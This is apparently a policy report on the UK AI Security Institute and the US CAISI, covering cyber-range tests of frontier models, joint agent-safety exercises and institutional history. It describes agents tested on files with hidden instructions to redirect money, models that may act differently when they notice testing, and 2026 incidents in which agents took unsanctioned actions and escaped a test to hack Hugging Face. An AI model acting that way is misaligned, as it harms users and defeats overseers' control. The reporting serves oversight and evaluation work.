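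Mythos Preview did not finish the institute's other range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary office computing part of the network, so the test showed little about its ability to attack the equipment itself. Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that by mid-May a newer version had finished Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6 of 10.

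The UK institute has also struggled to keep its forecasts up to date. In November 2025 it estimated that models' cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, then cut that to 4.7 months in February 2026, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat the faster trend too. An institute that stopped building tests would soon have none that could distinguish between the best models, and the UK institute is now planning ranges with active defences.

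### How far open models trail closed ones

The UK institute has also measured how quickly dangerous abilities spread to open-weight models, which anyone can download, strip of safeguards and run privately. The developer cannot take a model back once it is released, so the delay between a closed model gaining an ability and an open one matching it gives defenders time to prepare. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, put that delay at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

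The testers gave each model 70 short cyber tasks, with five attempts at each and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. A technically minded novice could usually solve the 18 easiest tasks, while the 8 hardest would typically need someone with ten years' experience. They then looked for an earlier closed model with a similar success rate. GLM-5.2, an open model released in June 2026, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On The Last Ones, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months before GLM-5.2. These two comparisons give the range of 4 to 7 months.

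The range given for the gap fits GLM-5.2 better than DeepSeek V4-Pro, the other open model in the study. DeepSeek's model was five months behind on the short tasks, but on The Last Ones it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best models for cyber work. The institute treats results from its cyber ranges as weaker evidence because it has only a few ranges. It also made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, so it may have slightly overestimated the gap. The 2025 figure comes from internal evaluations, so it is harder for outsiders to check that the gap has narrowed than to check its current size.

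The UK and US institutes soon added another case with a joint test of Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI released on 16 July 2026 and planned to make available as public weights by 27 July. CAISI (2026) published the assessment on 23 July. Kimi K3 reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average and finished it once in ten attempts, while the best American models averaged 28.5 steps. Its average was close to the 16 steps reached by Opus 4.6, a model five months older, which is consistent with the UK's estimate. But Kimi K3 also completed the whole range about three months after Mythos Preview first did. The delay therefore depends on whether defenders worry more about a model's typical attempt or its best one.

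The institutes produced the assessment in a week partly because they already had the range and results from other models. They also ran fewer tests than usual because of how Moonshot was hosting the model. Computing costs were probably not the main constraint. At the prices in the UK study, a full run of The Last Ones cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, so ten runs would cost about $850. Employing the experts who build and maintain a range probably costs far more.

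### Joint tests by the Network

Members of the Network held joint testing exercises in November 2024 and February 2025, and published a third in July 2025. The February exercise tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages. Singapore, Japan and the UK led it, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025).

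The exercise published in July 2025 was the largest of the three, and every member except the US took part. It tested AI agents, which plan and use tools to complete tasks on their own. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* explains that the main aim was to learn how to test agents rather than to rank them, so the members did not name the models. Singapore led a strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, with about 1,500 tasks across nine languages. Other members translated tasks and checked the results in their own languages, and Kenya wrote new tasks about fraud.

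*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes what an agent had to do to pass. If a user asked for help with a fraud, the agent had to refuse outright, and carrying out part of the request counted as a failure. In other tasks, the user asked for something harmless but a file contained a hidden instruction, for example to send the user's money to a stranger. The agent failed if it followed that instruction or if it refused the harmless request. All the tools were simulated, which made the test safer but less realistic.

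The agents passed about 40% of the tasks in English. The best pass rate in any language was about 57% for one model and 35% for the other. In an earlier exercise that used conversations, the best pass rates were around 99%. The two exercises used different models and topics, so the gap is only a rough sign that agents are harder to make safe than chatbots.

The exercise also tested whether AI models could do the marking. Two models judged each agent's behaviour and disagreed with human markers on about 23% and 28% of cases. They were too lenient in most languages. Newer models may be better judges, but an institute could not replace its human markers with models that have error rates like these.

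The UK, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran a separate set of hacking tests, varying the settings to see which ones mattered. Doubling the token limit from 2.5 million to 5 million produced almost no extra successes. Nine months later, Mythos Preview was still improving at 100 million tokens, so a limit that is high enough for one model can be far too low for a better one. In the joint tests, the agents also ran into faults in the test environment in 13–40% of the tasks they failed, and these faults may have caused some of the failures.

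Some members have since worked together in smaller groups. South Korea and Singapore jointly tested whether agents leak data in settings such as customer service, and described the test in Singapore AISI's *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents in Realistic Scenarios*.

### What the Network has agreed

In February 2026 the Network published a list of points on which its members agreed, based largely on their meeting in San Diego two months earlier. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* gives eight:

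- Decide what an evaluation is for before designing it.
- Explain the methods well enough for others to repeat the work.
- Choose whether to measure a model's best performance or its likely performance in use, and set up the test accordingly.
- Check the quality of the results, even when resources are short.
- Describe each evaluation separately.
- Make the main findings understandable to non-specialists.
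- State the uncertainty, and make test conditions resemble real use.
- Consider different languages and cultures.

Few scientists would object to anything on this list. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) points out that much of it matched the work of the US institute, CAISI, including draft guidance that CAISI had recently released.

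The members did not settle the harder questions of what evaluators should do first when money and staff are short, which details they should keep secret, how flexible a standard report should be, and how to test a whole AI system as opposed to the model inside it. They also did not agree on whether evaluations should use risk models. This gap is significant because the UK institute relies on risk models to interpret scores. Without them, a government can tell that one model is better at hacking than another, but it will struggle to tell when a model is good enough to be dangerous.

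Members have since published papers on several of these questions. Singapore's institute, for example, recommends testing whole systems in realistic environments and scoring how an agent reached a result as well as the result itself. Despite its broader title, the Network's July 2026 guidance covers only existing automated tests, mostly of capabilities. It leaves out tests of safeguards, studies of human users and most of the special problems of testing agents. An evaluator who followed it carefully could do roughly what the UK institute calls light testing. The members plan to work on agents next.

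### What a test cannot show

A model that breaks into a test system has shown that it can, but if it fails, someone with a better prompt or a larger budget might still get it to succeed. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) describes test results as a lower bound on capability for this reason. A model that answers 60% of a set of cyber security questions correctly will probably do about as well on similar ones, but the score is a poor guide to how it would perform in a different setting. Models may also behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested, and they do not always reveal that they have noticed.

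Some harms appear only when people use a model. A developer may connect it to new tools after release, or outsiders may find a way to get more out of it than the testers did. The damage also depends on things outside the model, such as how many people try to misuse it and how well their targets are defended. Studies that compare people working with and without AI can measure some of these effects, but the UK institute considers them too slow to run for every risk. The institute also tests models after release, and has proposed retesting them whenever a developer makes a major change or someone discovers a new way to draw out their abilities.

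## How did the UK build its institute, and how quickly?

The UK published its first tests of AI models in May 2024, 13 months after announcing the taskforce that became its institute. Two years later the institute had more than 100 technical staff, up from almost none at the start. When Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, became chair of the taskforce in June 2023, DSIT had about 1,500 civil servants, and only one of them, Nitarshan Rajkumar, was a researcher with experience of frontier AI. He had paused his PhD that April to advise the science secretary, Michelle Donelan.

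### The first year

Hogarth and Rajkumar began recruiting for the taskforce in July 2023. The first progress report from the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023), on 7 September, gave no headcount. It reported that the researchers had more than 50 years of combined experience in frontier AI, up from Rajkumar's three years in June. The second report, at the end of October, said the taskforce had tripled its research capacity, by which it meant that combined experience had reached 150 years. The number of researchers may have grown by more or less than that. Combined experience is an odd measure of capacity, because one professor with 15 years' experience counts as much as five engineers with three years each, who could probably build more tests. It also ignores how many hours each person worked for the taskforce, and Yarin Gal, the first research director, kept his post at Oxford.

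In February 2024, Hogarth's *AI Safety Institute* (2024) gave the first headcount, 23 technical researchers, and a target of 50 to 60 by the end of the year. Two early recruits were already leaving. David Krueger was returning to academia after six months, and Rumman Chowdhury, who had joined in October to work on harms to society, would collaborate with the institute in other ways. By May, the technical team had grown to more than 30 people, according to the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024).

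| Date | Technical researchers or staff | Combined experience of frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | 1 | 3 years |
| September 2023 | Not given | Over 50 years |
| October 2023 | Not given | 150 years |
| February 2024 | 23 | 168 years |
| May 2024 | Over 30 | Not given |
| June 2026 | Over 100 | Not given |
| October 2026 | Over 100 | Not given |

The taskforce still had a small team when it opened the Bletchley summit in November 2023 with short demonstrations of what could go wrong with AI. These were illustrations rather than systematic tests. By 5 February 2024 the institute had begun pre-deployment testing, which met the Bletchley statement's milestone of being ready for that year's models. In May it published its first results, from tests run in April on models that were already public. The tests covered hacking, chemistry and biology, safeguards, and the models' ability to act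 autonomously.

Oliver Ilott and Jade Leung, then the institute's director and chief technology officer, wrote in *Our First Year* that it had evaluated 16 models by November 2024. They said the institute could not publish all its results because many contained sensitive material.

### Passing 100 technical staff

The institute passed 100 technical staff sometime between May 2024 and June 2026. Its public figures are too sparse to narrow that range, and they can be out of date. One of its web pages still listed the old figure of "over 30" after the institute added a December 2025 post to it.

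The institute grew more steadily than it appears from the totals. Between February and May 2024 it gained at least eight technical staff, or a little over two a month. It needed to add about three a month to reach its target for the end of that year, but it is unclear whether it did, because the anniversary review by Ilott and Leung gave no headcount. It grew from just over 30 to 100 by June 2026, an average gain of nearly three a month. These figures are net of departures, so the institute must have hired faster than this.

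In a speech that October, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) still put the number of technical experts at "over a hundred". These figures are round, so the number may have grown somewhat, but the institute's duties have certainly grown. The government wants it to help shape technical standards during the UK's presidency of the G20 in 2027, and to work with the National Cyber Security Centre on how to respond to incidents involving AI agents. Cavanaugh and Camilleri call the technical staff the institute's most critical asset and warn against overstretching them. For example, they don't want the institute to become a research funder, although it already has more than £15 million to give out in grants.

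### The UK's build-up dates

- **Decision to create it:** 26 October 2023 for the institute, or April 2023 for the taskforce
- **First technical hire:** between July and early September 2023, for the taskforce
- **First published test of a model:** May 2024
- **Latest known number of technical staff:** more than 100, in October 2026

The institute published a test within seven months of Sunak's October speech, but that understates how long the work took, because the institute inherited the taskforce's researchers, partners and promises of access. It took between eight and ten months from the first hires, which is a better guide for a government starting with no staff.

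Ministers were proud of how quickly they had built the institute. In December 2023, Donelan told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee (*Oral evidence*, 2023) that it could already evaluate models, and that people in Brussels had told her the EU's AI Office would not be fully functional for two to three years. The comparison was not quite fair, since the AI Office also had to prepare to enforce a law. But the timing mattered, because companies were about to release another set of models and the UK had people ready to test them.

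### What made the speed possible

The taskforce had the prime minister's support from the start. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) traces the institute to a 2023 meeting in Downing Street between Sunak and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Sunak recalled them telling him that the pace of AI progress surprised even them. In June of that year, several large companies promised the taskforce early access to their models, when it had hardly anyone to test them.

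Hogarth reported to the prime minister as well as to Donelan. Ilott, the first director, came from the prime minister's private office and had run the Cabinet Office's Covid strategy team in the first year of the pandemic. The advisory board included the director of GCHQ, the UK's signals intelligence agency, and a deputy national security adviser. A technical team with no experience of government probably needed people like these as much as it needed researchers, to get its contracts, computing power and security arrangements through Whitehall.

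Money also came early. The government announced the £100 million in April 2023, so Hogarth did not have to win a budget before he could start hiring. Some of it was for the taskforce's other work, finding uses for AI in public services and strengthening the UK's own AI capabilities, which DSIT kept when the institute split off. In the founding paper, the government promised the institute the taskforce's 2024–25 level of funding every year until the end of the decade, as long as it could show that it still needed the money. The AI Security Institute most recently reported funding of £66 million a year, along with priority access to public computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion.

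The taskforce found it harder to recruit researchers than to get money. It said in its second report that its hardest challenge was persuading leading AI researchers to join the government, because companies offered much higher pay, more prestige and more to learn. "We can't compete on compensation, but we can compete on mission," Hogarth wrote. Leung joined from OpenAI that October. Geoffrey Irving, who led a safety team at Google DeepMind, joined the following February, although one potential recruit had told Hogarth the previous July that the taskforce might find some good people but would probably never get someone like Irving.

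Hogarth then used the names of Irving, Leung and the other senior researchers to advertise for more staff. This is a sensible way to recruit people who care about whom they work with, though nobody has measured how many joined for that reason. It would be hard for every country to copy, because few researchers have Irving's standing and several of them already lived in London or Oxford.

The taskforce also used experts from outside organisations. It had 11 partner organisations by October 2023, and the institute had more than 20 by February 2024. ARC Evals, a non-profit now called METR, had already tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic before their release. The security firm Trail of Bits worked on cyber risks, and the two founders of another non-profit, the Collective Intelligence Project, came on secondment. The institute's first-year output therefore came from more people than its own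 staff, and a country with fewer such organisations nearby would need to hire more people itself.

Some freedom from ordinary civil service hiring rules also helped, but it had limits. Hogarth called the taskforce a start-up inside government, but it had the same Treasury spending controls, conflict-of-interest policy and restrictions on jobs after leaving as the rest of DSIT. In May 2024 he mentioned "the difficulties and bureaucracy we've overcome" without giving details.

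Recruiting from industry brings in people with current knowledge of frontier models, but people also move from government to industry. Matt Clifford, who was vice-chair of the taskforce's advisory board in 2023, took a global lobbying role with Anthropic in 2026 while remaining chair of ARIA, a public research funder. Chi Onwurah, chair of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, called this a clear conflict of interest in the committee's letter *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). Her complaint was about ARIA, but the AI Security Institute draws on the same small group of people.

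### A narrower remit and new directors

In February 2025, the government replaced "safety" with "security" in the institute's name and narrowed its remit. Kyle (2025) told Onwurah's committee that the institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech, which DSIT was dealing with through other programmes. Bias had been among the institute's original areas for testing. The institute would concentrate on chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse, and a new team would work with the Home Office to study criminal misuse.

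The change was smaller than the new name implied. In his letter, Kyle left open the possibility that the models themselves could be dangerous, as well as the people misusing them. In June 2026 the institute still listed research on how AI could influence people's views and how society could cope with its wide adoption. The staff did not have to start again, so the renaming does not affect the build-up dates.

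The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* welcomed the prospect of more research on the security risks of AI, but warned that superficial checks in the name of security could lead to AI systems being declared safe too early. This worry has some force. Although the UK institute does not certify models as safe, companies often publish its findings in the technical reports they release with their models, and a reader could easily take that as approval.

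The institute has had several changes of leadership:

- Ilott became the taskforce's director by September 2023 and was still running the institute in November 2024.
- Adam Beaumont, formerly the chief AI officer at GCHQ, was in charge by December 2025 as interim director.
- Henry de Zoete took over in August 2026.

De Zoete had helped to conceive the institute in 2023 as an adviser to Sunak. By the end of November 2026 he had a fellow director, Burnikell, and both signed *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* with that title (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026).

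Leung stepped back as chief technology officer for personal reasons at the end of September and became vice-chair, the Cabinet Office announced. The institute therefore lost its longest-serving technical leader from day-to-day work within weeks of getting a new director. It kept some continuity, as Hogarth was still chair in June 2026 and Ilott had stayed in government. Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026) reports that Ilott now runs the AI Taskforce, a new unit in the Office for Prime Minister and Cabinet, separate from the 2023 taskforce.

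### A directorate without legal powers

The AI Security Institute is legally just part of a government department. In October 2026 it still described itself as a directorate of DSIT, three months after the government broke up DSIT. Parliament has never passed an act setting out the institute's purpose, and it can see unreleased models only if companies consent.

The first argument for leaving it that way was that legislation would be too slow. Donelan told MPs in December 2023 that a law took about a year to pass on average, while the next models were due within six months. She also thought nobody yet understood the risks well enough to legislate properly, and that a bad law could stifle innovation. She accepted that every country would have to legislate eventually. These were good reasons to start without a law, but they get weaker with each year the institute spends studying the risks.

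Labour had seemed ready to legislate. Its 2024 election manifesto, quoted in Ritchie's *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". That November, Ilott and Leung wrote that the government planned to put the institute on a statutory footing. Both wanted this because it would clarify how developers should work with the institute and give it the "power and independence" it needed.

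A law could provide either power or independence without the other. Parliament could make the institute a separate legal body, so that ministers could not rename it or change its remit by announcement, but still let companies refuse to provide models. Or it could give ministers the power to demand models and keep the institute testing them from inside a department, as it does now.

The government's answers to Parliament then moved away from legislation. In March 2025, Clark (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence*, still spoke of an ambition to legislate on the most powerful systems. Asked in July whether the institute would get statutory powers, Clark (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, replied that existing regulators should deal with most AI systems at the point of use. Lloyd (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, gave the House of Lords much the same answer in October.

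This reasoning works better for most AI than for frontier models. A health regulator can judge whether a hospital is using an AI system safely, but it has no reason to know whether the underlying model could help someone make a weapon, and it gets involved only after the model is released. So the ministers' answer is a strong argument against a single regulator for all AI, but a much weaker one against letting the institute inspect a few large developers.

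By 2026 ministers were also relying on the apparent success of voluntary access. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records that in June a minister told the Lords the institute was one of only a handful of organisations with access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before release. According to ITPro's *Reports*, Narayan said in August that he would consider making tests before release compulsory if that became the best way to keep people safe, but that he did not want to obsess over the mechanism. He called the UK's early access "really, really unique", shared only with the US.

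The access stopped the following month. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* describes how the Liberal Democrat leader, Ed Davey, questioned Burnham in the Commons about a report that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute. Access soon resumed, but the episode undermined the claim that goodwill was enough.

Legal powers might not have solved this problem, because a British law could not have cancelled the White House's reported request to the companies. A law could have barred them from selling an untested model in the UK. That might have given them a reason to object in Washington, but British users would have risked losing the model. A power to demand models would be more useful against a company that simply did not want to be tested.

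Voluntary cooperation also has an advantage, because a company that cooperates willingly may share more than one that is legally required to hand over a model. The institute could keep this advantage if it had legal powers but used them only when a company refused to cooperate.

MPs who want a law have the same doubts about goodwill, and they also worry about timing. In a Commons debate on AI safety in December 2025, one MP argued that if the government did not regulate at the right moment, it might be too late to get AI back under control. On 4 September 2026, after OpenAI agents had escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, Onwurah asked Narayan whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient. She also asked what companies had to report after such an incident and how confident the government was in their tests before release.

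In his October speech, Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary". He also pointed out that the laws parliament passed before 1833 to protect children in factories achieved little until the government appointed inspectors, four at first. The example supports building expertise, as the UK has done, but those inspectors had a law to enforce and the institute has none. On the same day, the Cabinet Office announced measures to strengthen cyber security law and find ways to report serious incidents and near misses, but these did not include a duty to give the institute a model.

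### The 2026 incident and calls for more scrutiny

The institute's own conduct became an issue in August 2026, when it disclosed that AI agents had taken unauthorised actions during its cyber test of 28 July. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* reports that Anthropic's Mythos 5 took most of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the rest, and that neither company sold the versions involved.

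In the *Fortune* column *A troubling rogue AI incident shows why the U.K. AI Security Institute*, Kahn (2026) argued that the institute deserved far more scrutiny. He noted that British policy experts often cited it as proof that government could be fast and innovative, and that other countries had copied it. He praised de Zoete and expected him to be more influential than earlier directors because the institute had moved to the centre of government.

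In *Control ownership perspective*, Ciaran Martin, the former head of the National Cyber Security Centre, agreed that the institute was responsible for the incident because it, not the developers, was running the test. But he gave it credit for accepting responsibility in a candid public account, and still regarded it as the world's leading independent evaluator of frontier AI security.

The government gave its fullest response on 7 September, in Narayan's statement to parliament. He grouped the incident with similar ones at OpenAI and Anthropic, all of which had happened in testing or development. He said the institute had stopped all relevant activity, investigated and published its findings, and was tightening its security with advice from the National Cyber Security Centre. He also said that existing good practice, together with thorough monitoring, would almost certainly have prevented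 all of the incidents. This was meant to reassure people about the technology, but it was an awkward admission about the government's own experts. On 1 October the AI Security Institute published an update on its security changes and acknowledged that there was more to do.

The institute carried out the investigation itself. Sunak objected to AI companies marking their own homework, and the same objection applies here, however candid the institute was. Parliament is the obvious outside check, but MPs were having trouble arranging a meeting.

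On the day of Narayan's statement, the chair of the Business and Trade Committee complained to de Zoete in a letter, *Business and Trade Committee meeting* (Byrne, 2026). He said that the committee had asked to meet the institute in July, as part of an inquiry into AI and the future of work, and had heard nothing definite for almost two months. The institute had then offered a date when MPs would be away for the party conferences. This was "not the way we expect public institutions to work together with Parliament", he wrote, and he asked for a reply by 15 September. De Zoete had been in the job for only about three weeks, so most of the delay came before he started.

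## What happened to the US institute after 2023?

The US announced its AI safety institute in November 2023, the month of the Bletchley summit, and a year later it was publishing tests of unreleased models with the UK. Since then it has changed its name twice and had several directors, on a budget of about $10 million a year. It still tests models, but in June 2026 the White House put other agencies in charge of judging how dangerous new models' hacking abilities are.

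### A year to the first test

The Biden administration put the institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's agency for measurement and technical standards. According to EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*, an online reference page, the institute signed voluntary agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 and had a consortium of more than 280 members, including the main AI companies. In November 2024 it published its first test, a joint evaluation with the UK of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

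The US institute ran its first test twelve months after the institute was announced, while the UK took seven. The UK had a head start from its taskforce, and its first published tests were of models already on sale, which anyone can test without an agreement. But for its first test, the US institute worked with the UK institute, which already had its own software and months of practice. The US institute's first major evaluation without the UK seems to have been of DeepSeek's models in September 2025, 22 months after the announcement.

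### Ten million dollars a year

Congress gave the institute up to $10 million for fiscal 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Granted AI's *NIST's Quiet AI Safety Empire*, a company blog post, gives the same amount for each of the two previous years. It also mentions a total of $55 million, of which only $10 million was for the institute. Longterm Wiki lists a government request of $82.7 million for the institute for fiscal 2025, so it may have received about an eighth of that amount. Neither the blog nor the wiki is an official source, though the blog's $10 million figure is consistent with the better-sourced one for 2026.

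The UK institute gets about eight times as much money as the US institute, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November. American salaries for AI researchers are also among the highest in the world, so the gap in what each institute can buy is probably even wider.

There is no public figure for the US institute's current headcount. As a rough guide, if each employee costs $250,000 a year including overheads, $10 million would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computing. The number could be higher if other agencies lend staff or pay for some of the work. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*, a recruitment notice from December 2025, invited guest researchers and non-profit partners as well as applicants for federal jobs. It asked for software engineers, AI research scientists, cyber and biosecurity experts and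 structural biologists to work in San Francisco or Washington. Like Hogarth's taskforce in London, the institute described itself as a start-up within government.

Some staff have certainly left. Longterm Wiki reports 73 layoffs at NIST before the first renaming, but does not specify how many of those people worked at the institute. The Associated Press also mentions departures without giving a number.

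The build-up dates for the US are therefore less complete than the UK's:

- **Decision to create it:** November 2023
- **First technical hire:** date unconfirmed, but before November 2024
- **First published test of a model:** November 2024, jointly with the UK
- **Latest known number of technical staff:** unconfirmed

### From safety to standards and innovation

In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, re-established the institute as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to SSTI, a non-profit that promotes technology-based economic development, the centre's new priorities included serving as the AI industry's main point of contact in the US government for testing and joint research. It would also develop guidelines for making AI systems more secure, sign voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators, and help industry write voluntary standards.

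Its dealings with companies had been voluntary before, so the main change was in what the work was for. President Trump's AI Action Plan gave the centre seventeen tasks, which included studying competition with other countries as well as security research and national security evaluations. By March 2026 NIST (2026) was presenting five areas of focus for the centre:

- spreading the use of AI through the US economy
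- encouraging other countries to adopt American AI
- tracking competition with China
- supporting the secure deployment of American AI
- protecting American AI from adversaries

Testing American models for dangers to the public could come under the fourth of these, though that is not the obvious reading. The centre's scientific work probably changed less than its public messaging. The recruitment notice still listed work on whether models could help with hacking, chemistry and biology, which are also the UK institute's main subjects. It also listed some new work, such as measuring foreign political bias in models.

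### "Super intelligence"

On 29 September 2026 Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or SI, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). By late October the centre had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

This second renaming does not seem to have changed the centre's task. *AI by any other name?* (Dickey) explains that the order left existing legal definitions alone for the time being. In *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, Giella (2026) quotes Trump's explanation, "It's not artificial, it's super," and reports that some agencies were still writing "AI" in December.

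The new term could still cause confusion, because most people in the field use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical AI that surpasses the best human minds in almost everything. The centre, which writes technical standards, now has to use the same word for the models it tests today. A foreign reader of its guidance on "super intelligence training" could easily misunderstand which systems the guidance covers.

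### Turnover at the top

Elizabeth Kelly, the director under Biden, left in February 2025. In April 2026 the government hired a new director and fired him within days. Chris Fall took over the same month and resigned in July.

Fall had spent most of his career managing government research, including as director of the Energy Department's Office of Science. The government gave no reason for his departure (Collins, 2026, *Trump's head of AI safety agency just resigned*), but a Commerce Department official said everyone had understood from the outset that the appointment was temporary (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). If so, the centre has had no settled director since April, except for one who lasted a few days.

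NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head. Commerce officials expected to name a permanent head within weeks, and Raman was already looking at candidates, but the post was still vacant more than three months later. Raman also has to run NIST, and a part-time head is badly placed to negotiate with AI companies or defend a small budget. The vacancy also makes recruitment harder, since the UK relied heavily on well-known leaders to attract other researchers.

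### Other agencies take the lead on cyber tests

An executive order of 2 June 2026 probably affected the centre's role more than either change of name. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities. The process would set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model", and the head of the NSA would decide which models had crossed it. The order does not mention the centre, but it directs the three agencies to consult the commerce secretary, through the director of NIST, along with several other officials.

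The order also required the agencies to design a voluntary early-access scheme, under which developers could let the government examine a covered model for up to 30 days before giving it to other trusted partners. Under the order, none of this may be read as a basis for compulsory licensing or approval before release.

The NSA has far more money and hacking experience than a $10 million centre, so there are good reasons to put it in charge of this kind of test. Putting it in charge also means that the centre's size is no longer a good measure of how well the US government as a whole can test models, at least for cyber capabilities. The NSA is unlikely to publish how many people work on the tests or what they find.

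### The White House and the centre

On 8 November 2026 the Associated Press reported that a White House office had recently asked the centre's officials to report to it informally. It also reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research, and that members of Congress had been asking since August why its reports on the safety of certain AI systems had stopped appearing.

The vacancy is on record, but the claim about the White House comes from two former officials who knew about the discussions and spoke anonymously to protect people still working at the centre. Because the arrangement is informal, there may be no document that could confirm it.

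Critics told the agency that politics could start to influence decisions on matters such as cyber security and biological weapons, and that the government might soften or hide findings that would embarrass AI companies. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists wanted nonpartisan or bipartisan experts to do this work. Others thought a centre closer to the president might get more attention and money.

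The centre was never very independent of politicians. It belongs to a department run by a member of the president's cabinet, who changed its name and priorities in 2025 without needing Congress's approval. The UK institute has also moved closer to its prime minister, but shortly afterwards it published an embarrassing account of its own failed containment, so closeness to politicians doesn't by itself prove that anyone is interfering with results. It becomes more worrying if the centre also publishes less, because outsiders then couldn't check what politicians say about a finding against an earlier version.

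The White House did not answer the agency's specific questions about the centre. It neither confirmed nor denied the new reporting line, and it did not explain why the centre's test results had stopped appearing. In a statement, it said that Trump had formally established a Super Intelligence Force and had asked his council of science and technology advisers for a report on risks. It also promised continued American leadership. Trump had announced the force in early October after meeting the heads of the largest AI companies, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*.

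In September Trump asked the leading AI companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact. Checking whether they keep to the pact would be an audit, and the administration has not said who will do it or how.

### What the centre has published

The centre was publishing by December 2026 at least, so it is too strong to say that it had stopped. NIST's list of the centre's work includes a test of GLM-5.3, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released on 14 August 2026. By 24 November, NIST had also posted the centre's recommendations on preparing for and responding to incidents during the training and testing of models, which had become an urgent subject after AI agents escaped that summer. Shortly afterwards, the centre released a draft guide to measuring uplift, meaning how much better people do at a task with AI than without it. It is accepting comments on the draft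 until 22 February 2027.

However, the last two are guidance and don't assess any model. All the models the centre has publicly tested in 2026 are Chinese: DeepSeek V4 Pro in April, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 in July, then GLM-5.3. Its last published safety evaluation devoted to an American company's model was in December 2024, when it tested OpenAI's o1 with the UK, though its reports on Chinese models do include American ones for comparison. The members of Congress may have had this gap in mind, since the centre had published two assessments in the month before they began asking.

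Chinese open-weight models are the easiest for the centre to write about, because it can download them without signing an agreement and no American company will complain about the result. Tracking China is also one of its official tasks. American companies let the centre test their best models before release, according to the recruitment notice, but the public cannot see how many it has tested or what it found.

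The centre's reports on Chinese models are substantial. Its 21-page assessment of GLM-5.2, published on 17 July 2026, a month after the model came out, draws on the centre's own tests and on results from Z.ai. To compare models that had taken different tests, the centre used item response theory, a method from educational testing that accounts for each question's difficulty. On the resulting scale, a lead of 400 points means ten times the odds of solving a task. If one model has a 50% chance of solving a task, a model 400 points ahead has about a 91% chance.

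CAISI found that GLM-5.2 seemed harder to hijack or jailbreak than other Chinese open-weight models it had tested. The centre noted that this matters less when users can remove a model's safeguards.

The centre has also kept signing agreements, including one for joint research with the non-profit OpenMined and another to help the General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's purchasing, evaluate AI before buying it. In July 2026, NIST as a whole unveiled a new evaluation platform that will use exclusive data to grade models in selected areas, according to Kelley (2026), in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*.

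### A chemistry test made with Scale AI

The centre's most detailed recent work with a company is DualChem, a chemistry benchmark that Scale AI published in October 2026. Scale makes tests and training data for AI developers. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes 600 questions on subjects such as designing and synthesising molecules. Experts chose the questions, and reviewers with PhD-level knowledge checked them.

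Older benchmarks tended to use plainly harmful requests. DualChem's questions are ambiguous because the same chemical process could produce something useful or something dangerous. A model that refused all of them would be useless to chemists, so the benchmark tests models' judgment of the risk as well as their knowledge.

Scale ran about 30 frontier models on the test. They typically got about half the questions right, and the best reached roughly 67%. They did worse at judging risk than at chemistry. Their assessments of how serious a question was often differed from those of experts, and when they identified a possible harmful use, they usually answered anyway. Scale's researchers had expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern. These are the company's own results, and Scale hopes to build more tests for the government, so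 it has a commercial interest in showing that the first one was worthwhile.

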